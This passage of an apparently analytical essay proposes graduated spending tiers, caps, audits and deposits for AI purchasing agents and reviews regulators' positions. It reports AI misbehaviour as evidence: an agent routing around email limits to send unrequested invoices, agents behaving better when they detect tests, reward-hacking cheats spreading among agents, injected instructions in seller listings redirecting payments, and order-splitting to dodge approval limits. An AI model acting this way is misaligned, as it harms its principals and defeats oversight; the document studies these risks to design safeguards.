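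| 4. Independently verified | Tier 3 evidence, full due diligence on the company and its owners, an independent test, and six months at Tier 3 | $20,000 per payment, $100,000 per month | Also foreign sellers in countries named in the mandate | Irreversible payments above $2,000 wait 24 hours | New foreign sellers; two people for orders above $10,000 |

Under the lowest-rating rule, an agent has to meet every requirement for its tier. A large company can't skip the test by showing its accounts, and an excellent model can't reach Tier 2 without an identified principal.

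Sharif's scheme has daily limits but no monthly ones, so an L3 agent could spend $150,000 in thirty days and an L4 agent $6 million. This schedule uses monthly caps, measured over any thirty days. From Tier 2 upwards, the monthly cap covers all of a principal's agents at the payment firm, so starting more agents doesn't raise the total.

At Tier 1, where one person may control a thousand keys, the firm also caps what each seller may receive from unidentified agents.

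The mandate and the principal's own account still apply, so the most an agent can spend on one order is

limit = min(tier cap, mandate limit, account limit)

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends enforcing spending caps, approved-payee lists and revocation as close to the wallet as possible, and leaving questions of judgement to other software or people. For example, a wallet can easily check whether a payment is below $200, but not whether the furniture maker needs more hinges.

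### A purchasing agent moves through the tiers

The furniture maker is a small shop with a purchasing manager and one agent, which a software company runs for it. Its bank has already checked the company, and the payment firm accepts the bank's confirmation. In March the manager signs a mandate for hinges and screws. The agent starts at Tier 2, where the $200 cap overrides the mandate's limit of $250 per order.

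Its first order is for 200 hinges and totals $180. The seller is new and the order is above $50, so the manager has to approve it. She needs only 20 hinges and corrects the quantity, which only someone who knew about the week's work could have recognized as a mistake.

By June the agent has placed 54 orders without an upheld complaint, and the manager wants it to buy drawer runners, which cost about $640 per order. The payment firm asks for proof that she may sign for the company, then tests the agent with simulated sellers, some of whom charge twice or quote more than their listed price. The agent passes. The manager also signs a new mandate that covers drawer runners and allows up to $1,500 per order, since a higher tier doesn't change what she has authorised. *ATTP* recommends keeping the old limits for another 24 hours after a promotion, and the payment firm does so to give the manager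 time to object if someone else requested the upgrade.

In July the agent receives a message saying that the hinge supplier has changed banks. It prepares to pay a $950 invoice to the new account. The amount is below the $1,000 approval limit, but the payee is new, so the payment firm holds the payment. The firm contacts the manager through its own app, because whoever sent the message might also be able to influence what the agent showed her. She phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice and learns that it has not changed banks. The firm cancels the payment and blocks the new account. It keeps the agent at Tier 3, because the agent followed the rule requiring approval, but it adds similar messages to its test.

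In September the software company replaces the agent's model. The payment firm immediately applies the Tier 2 limits, because the evidence that justified Tier 3 came from the old model. It doesn't move the agent to Tier 1, since it still knows who the furniture maker is. The manager can pay for a $700 order herself from the company's bank account, so the lower limit takes some of her time but doesn't stop production.

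In the new test, the agent pays four of ten repeat charges. The firm makes the demotion to Tier 2 formal and tells the software company which tasks the agent failed. The software company adds an ordinary program that compares every charge with past receipts and listed prices before the agent can pay. The agent then passes the test, and the firm returns it to Tier 3 after two weeks without a problem.

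A person who lost access to a higher account tier might be unable to receive wages or pay rent, whereas the furniture maker loses only some convenience if its agent is demoted. A payment firm can therefore demote an agent on weaker evidence than it would need to restrict a customer's account, as long as the customer can still pay in person.

### Triggers and responses

The response to a trigger should fit the likely problem. Asking for the company's registration papers again won't help if someone has stolen the agent's key, and asking the principal to confirm a payment is pointless if the principal is dishonest.

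| Trigger | First response | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Value: an order above the approval limit, or five times the agent's average | Ask the principal | Refuse the order; demand more evidence if the principal wants a higher limit |
| Speed: more than ten payments in a minute | Hold all payments and ask the operator for the cause | Lower the tier for a fault; revoke the credential if someone stole the key |
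| New payee | Hold the payment and ask the principal through a separate channel | Cancel it and block the payee |
| Cross-border payment | Demand evidence of who the seller is and what the payment is for | Refuse it |
| New sub-agent | Demand its mandate and count its spending towards the main agent's limit | Block the sub-agent; lower the main agent's tier if it keeps creating unauthorised ones |
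| Changed model | Lower the tier until the agent passes a new test | Keep the lower tier |
| Complaint | Hold payments to the seller involved and demand the order records | Lower the tier if the complaint is justified; revoke for fraud |

Under the rule in *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a person has to sign a sub-agent's mandate, the sub-agent's budget has to fit within what the main agent has left, and everything the sub-agent spends also counts against the main agent's budget. If the furniture maker's agent has $600 left this month, it can't give ten sub-agents $200 each.

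Wang's system checks eight things before each payment, including the amount, the time of day, the payee and the remaining budget. If a payment fails any check, the system sends it to a person. Adding an approved address requires that person's explicit consent, and raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan. But an agent can have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. If the manager signed a new $200 policy but forgot to cancel an old one for $5,000, the agent could still spend $5,000. The schedule above avoids this by always applying the lowest limit.

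The user who approves requests can become careless. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 approval requests in 30 minutes, hoping that the user will start approving them without looking. Legitimate payments can have the same effect. Wang hypothesises that the system will automatically block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while interrupting at most 5 percent of legitimate ones, though this still needs testing. If it only just meets both targets, and 10 in every 10,000 payments are unauthorised, it would block nine of those and interrupt about 500 legitimate payments. A user who has found nothing wrong with the last fifty requests will probably not read the next one carefully.

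A payment firm should therefore ask about relatively few payments and show enough detail for the manager to give a useful answer. "Approve $950?" is much worse than "The agent wants to pay your hinge supplier's invoice into a bank account you have never used." The firm could also limit the number of requests per hour and hold further payments until the manager has time to review them.

Some payments only need to be recorded. Singapore's central bank has proposed a framework called SAFR for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. It has four possible outcomes, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. Under "observe", a payment firm might record a $20 order placed at an unusual hour and act only if more followed. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards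 for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR was published on 3 July and is not regulatory guidance, so banks have no duty to use these outcomes.

Holding a payment is often the best first step because the firm can release it later. Lowering the tier, like revocation, limits only future payments. Wang points out that freezing an agent doesn't recall payments it has already signed and released. The firm therefore has to respond to an irreversible payment before the money leaves.

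### Why price is a poor measure of risk

A scheme based only on money would let a Tier 2 agent spend $12 to register a web address that looks almost like a bank's, which someone could use to steal passwords. It would require Tier 4 for a $2,500 rent payment to the same landlord every month, which is usually much safer.

Price measures what the buyer pays, but the harm may fall on someone else or come later. A free trial can turn into a $400 subscription. An agent could cancel the furniture maker's fire insurance without paying anything, and the shop might find out only after a fire. Price is at best a rough guide to the risk factors in the AI agent framework from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. These include what an agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how independently it works.

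Hsu and colleagues divide an agent's actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading information to creating or delegating to other agents. Judged only by its actions, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. That comparison changes when the files are sensitive, since an agent that reads customers' medical records can do serious harm without altering anything.

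A cap on purchases can also miss most of the cost. In a second set of tasks, Chen and colleagues gave the agents financial research questions and let them buy data. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data, but running the model cost $2.20. To control its agent's total cost, the furniture maker needs a separate budget for computing.

The schedule therefore needs a list of permitted functions alongside its caps, and a payment should go through only if it satisfies both. Buying ordinary goods could come with Tier 2. Some functions should need their own permission at every tier, even when they cost nothing. These include anything that sellers should never supply to an unidentified agent, such as personal data or services that pass money on, as well as:

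- creating another agent or giving it spending power
- renting computers with internet access
- agreeing to subscriptions or other continuing obligations
- changing passwords, access rights or a payee's bank details
- ordering goods that the law restricts, such as certain chemicals

The evidence required for each permission should match what the permission lets the agent do. A chemical supplier might ask for a licence, and a data broker might ask why the buyer wants someone's address. Proof of identity is rarely enough, because a stalker can have a valid passport. For subscriptions, a limit on the total commitment may be more useful than extra documents. If the manager allows up to $500, a one-year contract at $45 a month exceeds the limit because it costs $540 in total.

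Payment firms often can't see what an agent is buying, so sellers would have to help enforce these permissions, perhaps by looking them up in a registry. Sellers would also need to check the main agent and its sub-agents together, because a group of agents can do things that none of them could do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

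## Would the limits hold when agents are copied, changed or misled?

A cap of $50 a day keeps the damage from one faulty agent small, but an operator can run a thousand copies of it. If *n* agents each have a daily cap of *c*, and the payment firm takes *T* days to detect misuse, then

loss ≤ *n* × *c* × *T*

A thousand agents with a $50 cap can therefore lose $150,000 in three days without any of them exceeding its limit.

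This is the earlier formula for exposure, with *n* now counting agents instead of wallets. An operator can raise *n* at almost no cost, perhaps without meaning to. Arbel and colleagues cite a description of Kimi K2.5 as a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents by itself. If each sub-agent had its own $50 daily cap, one request from one user could put $15,000 at risk over three days.

A daily cap that resets at midnight has the same weakness as Mexico's calendar-month limits. Misuse that starts at 11 p.m. and lasts 72 hours falls on four calendar days, so the thousand agents can lose $200,000.

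### One cap for all the copies

One fix is to cap the responsible person instead of each agent. If all of a person's agents share a daily cap of *C*, then *T* days of misuse can lose at most *C* × *T*, however many copies there are. With a shared cap of $1,000 a day, three days of misuse cost at most $3,000. The illustrative schedule has a shared monthly cap, so a Tier 2 principal could lose no more than $1,000 in any thirty days.

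Copies of an agent can exceed a shared cap by making payments at the same time. If a thousand copies request payments at once, and the firm's software checks the running total before recording any of them, all the payments may go through. To prevent this, the software has to set each amount aside before it approves the payment.

A thief who can buy verified identities gets a new spending cap with each one, as he would with mule accounts. Suppose each identity costs $20 and allows $1,000 of spending a month. Stealing $150,000 in a month then takes 150 identities, which cost him $3,000, so he makes $147,000. He can also use each identity at several payment firms, unless the firms share their records.

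None of this limits harm an agent can do without spending. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 on real-world transactions, but they sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work nobody had ordered.

One agent, running Qwen 3.8, sent $12,350 of that. After reaching its email provider's sending limit, it paid for a second email service, which soon blocked it too. It then switched to invoices from the payments company Stripe, because Stripe emails them to the customer. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The $300 balance did not limit how much the agent could bill, and the email limits only led it to find another channel. A payment firm would need a separate cap on what an agent may bill, and could hold a new seller's incoming payments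 for a few days.

### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its payments, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it makes *n* payments without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could plausibly be after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

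After 300 payments without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. If payments are capped at $50 and each failure loses the whole payment, the expected loss at that bound is at most 50 cents per payment. Keeping it at 50 cents with a $5,000 cap requires lowering the bound to 0.01 percent, which takes 30,000 payments without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The furniture maker's agent placed 54 orders in about three months. At that pace it would need about 17 months to make 300 payments and well over a century to make 30,000.

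By this measure, the 50 orders that the illustrative schedule requires for Tier 3 are weak evidence. An agent with 50 clean orders could still fail up to 6 percent of the time, an expected loss of $120 on a $2,000 payment. The test of the agent and the manager's approval of large orders have to provide most of the protection. The 6 percent rate is a worst case, though, and many agents with that record probably fail much less often. The buyer can also return some wrong orders.

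An operator who can copy agents can pick the copies with clean records. An agent that fails on 1 percent of its payments has about a 5 percent chance of making 300 in a row without a failure. If an operator ran 1,000 such agents, about 49 would finish with clean records, and they would be no better than the other 951. Even with 20 copies, the chance that at least one finishes with a clean record is about 63 percent. The payment firm should therefore keep one record for the whole configuration, including the failures of copies that the operator has deleted.

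A record also misses failures that nobody notices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and none needed approval beforehand. One employee ended up with two identical snowboards, but the employees were broadly satisfied.

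Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Items sold for about $20 on average, and Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item. Opus also sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that a purchasing agent could probably overpay by 12 percent on every order for years without anyone complaining.

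An agent can also avoid failures by doing very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents started 15 real businesses, and each lost between $18 and $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from 30 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. A payment firm that looked only at losses would give Astra the highest limit.

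### When the agent or its work changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the next payment resembles the previous ones, so the count has to restart after each update to the model. If a software company updates its purchasing agent every month and the agent places 18 orders between updates, the bound for the current version never falls below about 17 percent.

Under the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, changes that can void a profile include a new model, the removal of an important control, and new ways of delegating work to other agents. They leave open which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. They also consider a stricter rule, under which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone confirms or retests it. This would catch some changes the operator forgot to report.

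The agent's work can change while its software stays the same. A record of buying 300 boxes of screws is poor evidence that an agent can be trusted to buy a $5,000 machine. A fraudster could also have his agent make 300 one-dollar payments to a seller he controls, losing only the fees, and then use the higher cap those payments earn to steal. A payment firm should therefore give an agent credit only for payments of a similar size and kind, made to sellers unconnected to its operator.

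Some failures appear only after an agent has been running for a while. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Andon Labs gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a $21,000 budget to manage a café in Stockholm. The agent arranged electricity, permits and accounts with wholesalers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee suspected that the agent forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the model's working memory. If so, a trial that ended before the memory filled up would have missed the problem.

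An agent might also behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose it never fails in tests that it recognises but fails on 5 percent of real payments. After 300 simulated payments without a failure, the firm would put the failure rate at no more than 1 percent. Invented company names or unusually tidy invoices might reveal the test. The agent could also fail more often on large payments than on small ones if it treated a large amount as a sign that the payment was real.

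Hsu and colleagues propose benchmarks with hidden scenarios that change regularly. This makes it harder to train an agent on the answers, but the agent may still recognise that the seller is simulated. They list agents that can recognise tests among their open research questions.

### When copies fail together

A thousand copies that each make one payment a day would make 30,000 payments in a month. Pooling their records would justify raising the cap to $5,000 only if the copies failed independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

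Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. But a thousand purchasing agents from one software company might well share a model and most of their instructions, and the same forged invoice could fool them all.

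A standard rough correction shows how much this matters. If *m* copies face each situation together, and ρ measures how closely their failures are correlated, from 0 to 1, then

effective payments = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is only 0.1, a month of 30,000 clean payments from 1,000 copies provides about as much evidence as 297 independent payments, and the bound is back at 1 percent. If the copies always fail together, the record provides only as much evidence as 30 independent payments, and the bound is 10 percent.

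Correlated failures make the worst days much worse without changing the average loss. Suppose each of the thousand copies makes one $50 payment a day and fails 1 percent of the time, so the firm loses an average of $500 a day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and a loss above $1,250 is very rare. If all the copies fail together, the firm loses $50,000 on one day in 100 and nothing on the other days. After three months without a loss, it could easily believe that the agents never fail.

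Agents on different models can also fail together. Large banks now have internal platforms where staff build their own agents, and Hsu and colleagues point out that one compromised tool or overly generous permission template would affect every agent on such a platform at once. The problem would not show up in any individual agent's profile.

Supervision by a second agent may not help much if both agents have the same weaknesses. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran small shops in the company's offices, and another Claude agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the executive arrived. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their use of the same model. Requiring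 the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer worked better.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agent to report a task it could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that simply returned the expected wrong answer.

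Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Testing these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a team.

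Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The record may have given them a working method as well as a sign of what the team tolerated.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about a faulty test, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds. But in small teams, a warning helped much less if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

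The experiments used programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread by itself. The cheating also did not always carry over to new work. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than the competing OpenAI model.

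A log of approved payments could similarly spread ways of evading limits. If one purchasing agent gets a $1,800 order past a $1,000 approval limit by splitting it in two, and the log marks both halves as approved, other agents may copy it. The payment firm should add up related orders before approving them, and operators should consider whether their agents need to see each other's payments.

### Agents that believe the wrong seller

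A dishonest seller doesn't need to alter an agent if it can mislead it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the agent.

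Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and text disguised as instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to how often current agents would be fooled.

Agents also made bad choices when the offers were honest. All the models chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, so a fast reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Spending caps would not detect any of this, because the agent pays an approved amount to a real business for something the customer asked for.

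Newer models seem to be better at noticing lies. In one experiment from Anthropic's 2026 work, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied some of the time. The agent could detect the liar only by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent. An operator who picks a cheaper model may therefore get one that is easier to deceive.

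People can also talk an agent into giving things away. Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test its shopkeeper agent. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A cap on payments would not have stopped them, because the agent gave away stock, not money. An agent that sells needs a limit on discounts and free items, and ordinary code should enforce it.

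### Retests and random audits

Retesting an agent after each update is the most direct way to deal with a changed model. A payment firm can run 300 simulated purchases overnight, as many as the furniture maker's agent would make in 17 months of real use. The purchases have to differ, because 300 versions of one trick reveal little more than a single test would. The firm also has to know that the model has changed, and an operator may not tell it. Testing some agents in groups, with a shared record, would help reveal the kind of contagion that Vaid found.

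Operators can also reduce the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few copies first. If ten of the thousand copies get the new version, and each keeps its $50 daily cap, a fault that takes three days to detect costs at most $1,500. This does not help with a fault that appears only after several weeks.

Random audits of real payments avoid the problem of agents recognising tests, because an agent can't tell in advance which payments someone will examine. If the firm audits a fraction *q* of payments and its auditors recognise every bad one they examine, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one after about 3/*q* bad payments, or 150 at a 2 percent audit rate. Copying the agent makes the fraud easier to catch. If a thousand copies each make one bad payment in a day, the audit should pick out about 20 of those payments. If the firm acts on the same day, *T* falls from three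 days to one, and the loss falls from $150,000 to $50,000.

An audit is much weaker against a single large theft, which a 2 percent audit would miss 98 percent of the time. The firm should therefore examine every very large payment and a random sample of the rest. Auditors also need to compare prices, or they will miss the kind of overpayment that people in *Project Deal* failed to notice.

Letting other agents see the result of an audit helps, but only partly. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent.

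### Delays and deposits

A delay gives the firm time to cancel a payment before the money leaves. Hsu and colleagues class a trade as partly reversible while it is within a cancellation window. The threshold for a delay has to apply to the combined payments of all a principal's agents, or a thousand copies could each stay just below it.

Suppose the firm lets a principal's agents spend $2,000 a day immediately and holds everything above that for four days. The thousand copies try to spend $50,000 a day, and the firm notices after three days. By then $6,000 has gone, but the firm can still cancel the other $144,000. A 24-hour hold, like the one at Tier 4 of the illustrative schedule, would save much less unless it led someone to look at the payment. Longer holds also hurt honest buyers. The furniture maker may need hinges tomorrow, but the supplier won't ship them until it is sure of being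 paid.

A deposit makes misuse expensive for whoever controls the agent. The operator or principal pays it in advance and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. If misuse brings in a gain of *g*, and the firm catches it with probability *r*, a deposit of *D* deters a person who cares only about money when

*r* × *D* > *g*

An agent with a $50 daily cap that goes undetected for three days can steal up to $150. If the firm catches half of all thieves, the deposit must be more than $300 to deter theft. A thief running a thousand such agents would need more than $300,000, even with a thousand false names. Deposits are most useful where identities are easy to get or the firm doesn't ask for one.

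Deposits are also hardest on people with little money. The vegetable trader could not easily leave $300 with a payment firm, so a compulsory deposit would exclude some of the customers that tiered accounts were meant to reach. Honest people can lose their deposits too if someone steals an agent's key or the agent makes a mistake. A firm that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to call mistakes misuse, so the money should go to the victims and an independent party should decide disputed cases.

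It is less clear whether a deposit would influence the agent itself. By the reasoning of Arbel and colleagues, a deposit might deter an agent that needs the money for a longer project. It wouldn't deter a purchasing agent that pays a forged invoice in good faith, because that agent has no reason to think it is risking the deposit.

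## Who would set the tiers, and who would pay when an agent exceeds them?

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted graduated tiers for AI agents. Britain's financial regulator plans a framework for agents and Singapore has published guidance, but payment firms in both countries still decide for themselves which agents to admit and how much those agents may spend. The rules on who pays when an agent overspends date from a time when a person approved nearly every payment.

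### Regulators, payment networks and standards bodies

A financial regulator can impose the same tiers on every firm it licenses, as Mexico's central bank does with account levels. A firm that ignores them risks a fine or the loss of its licence. But the regulator has power only over activities that the law assigns to it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that general-purpose AI tools could influence people's financial decisions without clear oversight, because they may fall outside the activities that the regulator oversees. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and pays in stablecoins might not deal with a licensed firm.

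Payment networks enforce their rules through contracts. Visa or Mastercard could require the banks on its network to apply tiers, and the banks could pass the requirement on to shops. A network can fine or expel a bank that refuses, and its rules apply in many countries at once. It can also act before a legislature does. According to Mills, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February 2026. However, a card network's rules don't cover a bank transfer or an x402 payment. Networks also earn fees from payments, so they have a reason to prefer high limits.

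If regulators do nothing, the networks' rules become the default. The UK has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify agents and no register of the firms that run them. Mills therefore expects liability to depend on the rules of each network or platform, and revoking an agent to work differently on each. Small firms would struggle most with the cost of complying with several sets of rules, and regulators would see only what the platforms chose to disclose.

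Standards bodies, such as the FIDO Alliance, can define how to record a limit so that every shop's software reads it the same way. They can't force anyone to use the format, but a regulator or network can require it, as the card networks did with their data security standard, PCI DSS, which binds shops through their contracts with banks. Without such a requirement, firms need a commercial reason to adopt a standard. GLEIF argues that the economics of agent identity deserve as much attention as the legal and technical design, partly to keep users from being locked into one platform.

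A sensible division would have the regulator decide what evidence each tier requires and who bears which losses. Payment firms could set each tier's monetary limits from their own loss records, in a format that a standards body maintains. A regulator that wrote the limits into law would probably revise them too slowly, as Nigeria did with its naira limits, and AI models change faster than currencies usually do.

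### What regulators have said

The FCA's position shifted during 2026. In April, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, promised "no new rules" on AI (Rusu 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*). In June, its chief executive, Rathi, said that accountability for regulated activities must remain clear, but that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas (Rathi 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*).

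The Mills Review, which followed in July, recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including valid instructions, a link to an identity, and a mandate that the consumer can revoke and whose limits a firm can verify. It proposes developing the standards within Open Finance, a programme that lets people share their financial data between firms, but acknowledges that agents may spread before that programme matures.

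The Review comes close to the reasoning behind tiers. It says the FCA's expectations should be proportionate to an agent's autonomy and risk, and it describes autonomy with the same five roles that Feng and colleagues used, from operator to observer. But these roles don't specify spending limits, so a payment firm could classify the furniture maker's agent correctly and still not know whether to let it spend $200 or $20,000.

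In October, Rusu returned to the subject in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at a Bloomberg event. The FCA now planned a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). This doesn't necessarily break the April promise, since the FCA could build much of the framework by explaining how existing rules apply.

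The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplies the AI. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

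The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments from agents, and what liabilities they would take on. A bank could reasonably refuse all such payments. On 30 November, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported a further FCA statement that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, along with examples of good and poor practice.

The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. It is also due to review which activities it regulates within three to six months of the Mills Review, or by about January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. But Parliament decides which activities the FCA regulates, so the FCA can't on its own extend regulation to every company that offers an agent. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has raised the possibility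 of a regulatory framework designed for autonomous agents, with kill switches to protect markets.

A financial regulator's tiers would still cover only part of what agents do. If an agent buys someone's home address from a data broker, for example, the purchase may concern the data protection regulator more than the financial regulator. An agent working across several platforms can come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a March 2026 paper in which the four UK regulators responsible for these areas identified gaps between their regimes.

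Singapore's framework for AI agents covers all kinds of organisations. According to Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, it advises them to assess the risks before using an agent, limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide where a person must approve its actions, and educate users. Each organisation chooses its own limits and checkpoints. Neither the framework nor the separate SAFR proposal from Singapore's central bank is regulatory guidance, so neither obliges a payment firm to adopt tiers.

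### The IMF staff note

Davidovic and Tourpe wrote their April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund. To keep a language model's unpredictable choices apart from the fixed rules of payment systems, they would divide a payment into three layers:

1. *Intent.* The agent works out that the furniture maker needs hinges, compares suppliers and proposes a $180 order. It can use its judgement freely because nothing in this layer moves money.
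2. *Authorisation.* Ordinary software checks the proposal against the signed mandate, the spending limits and rules such as sanctions lists. If the proposal fails, the software rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision.
3. *Settlement.* The payment system moves the money exactly as authorised, after which the payment is legally final. Agents don't normally operate here.

A tier's cap would belong in the authorisation layer. People would still use judgement to choose the cap, but the software would apply it without using any. The layers are meant as a design principle and may not describe every payment system.

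The law fits this design poorly. Under most payment rules, a firm should be able to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. The manager's mandate from March does not specify a particular box of hinges ordered in June, so the firm has to show that the mandate covers the order.

The note supports human approval for payments that are high-risk or above a threshold, but it gives no amounts. Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that a company that times its payments carefully may run short of cash if a payment has to wait for a manager, and that people can't respond fast enough when many agents fail at once. Many of the safeguards therefore have to be automatic.

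They would similarly spread the controls for stopping agents across the payment system and use graduated responses to contain the damage. A single kill switch could fail, or an attacker could use it to halt everyone's payments. For the furniture maker's agent, a graduated response could mean holding one suspicious payment, then lowering the agent's cap, and freezing the agent only if the problem continued.

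Davidovic and Tourpe ask regulators to "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, with verifiable identities linked to legal entities. Incode's quotation makes their note sound like a demand for mandatory agent identities, and coverage that reports a firm call for mandatory know-your-agent checks overstates their position. They say they are not proposing prescriptive policy, and their views are not necessarily the IMF's. The disclaimer about policy doesn't fit the whole note, because they also say that policymakers should monitor agents in real time and that regulators should allow supervised tests.

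### Tiers in another country

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has reached Tier 3 with a British payment firm, and its owner also wants to use it with a firm in Singapore. The Singaporean firm has no duty to recognise the tier. It could copy the British limit, start the agent at the lowest tier, or accept the evidence behind the British tier and set its own limit. The last option seems best, because a recent test result means much the same in both countries, whereas a $2,000 cap also reflects local fraud rates and refund rules.

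Recognition could also multiply the caps. With a Tier 2 account in each of ten countries, a principal could spend $10,000 a month instead of $1,000. A shared running total would prevent that, but the firms would have to send other countries records of the principal's purchases.

A sensible rule can fail when countries apply it differently. Large banks already ignore FATF's lighter identity requirements for small cross-border transfers for this reason. Mills suggests working with international standard-setters on common principles, and expects the most autonomous agents to need consistent rules across countries. Currency is another obstacle. Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) argues that agent payments can't grow much if they all settle in US dollars, and that countries need regulated digital money in their own currencies.

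### When an agent exceeds its mandate

Mills notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality. When an agent exceeds its tier, the loss therefore has to fall on the principal, the operator, the payment firm, the seller or the developer. Clifford Chance finds that generally no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, so lawyers have to apply the ordinary rules on unauthorised payments.

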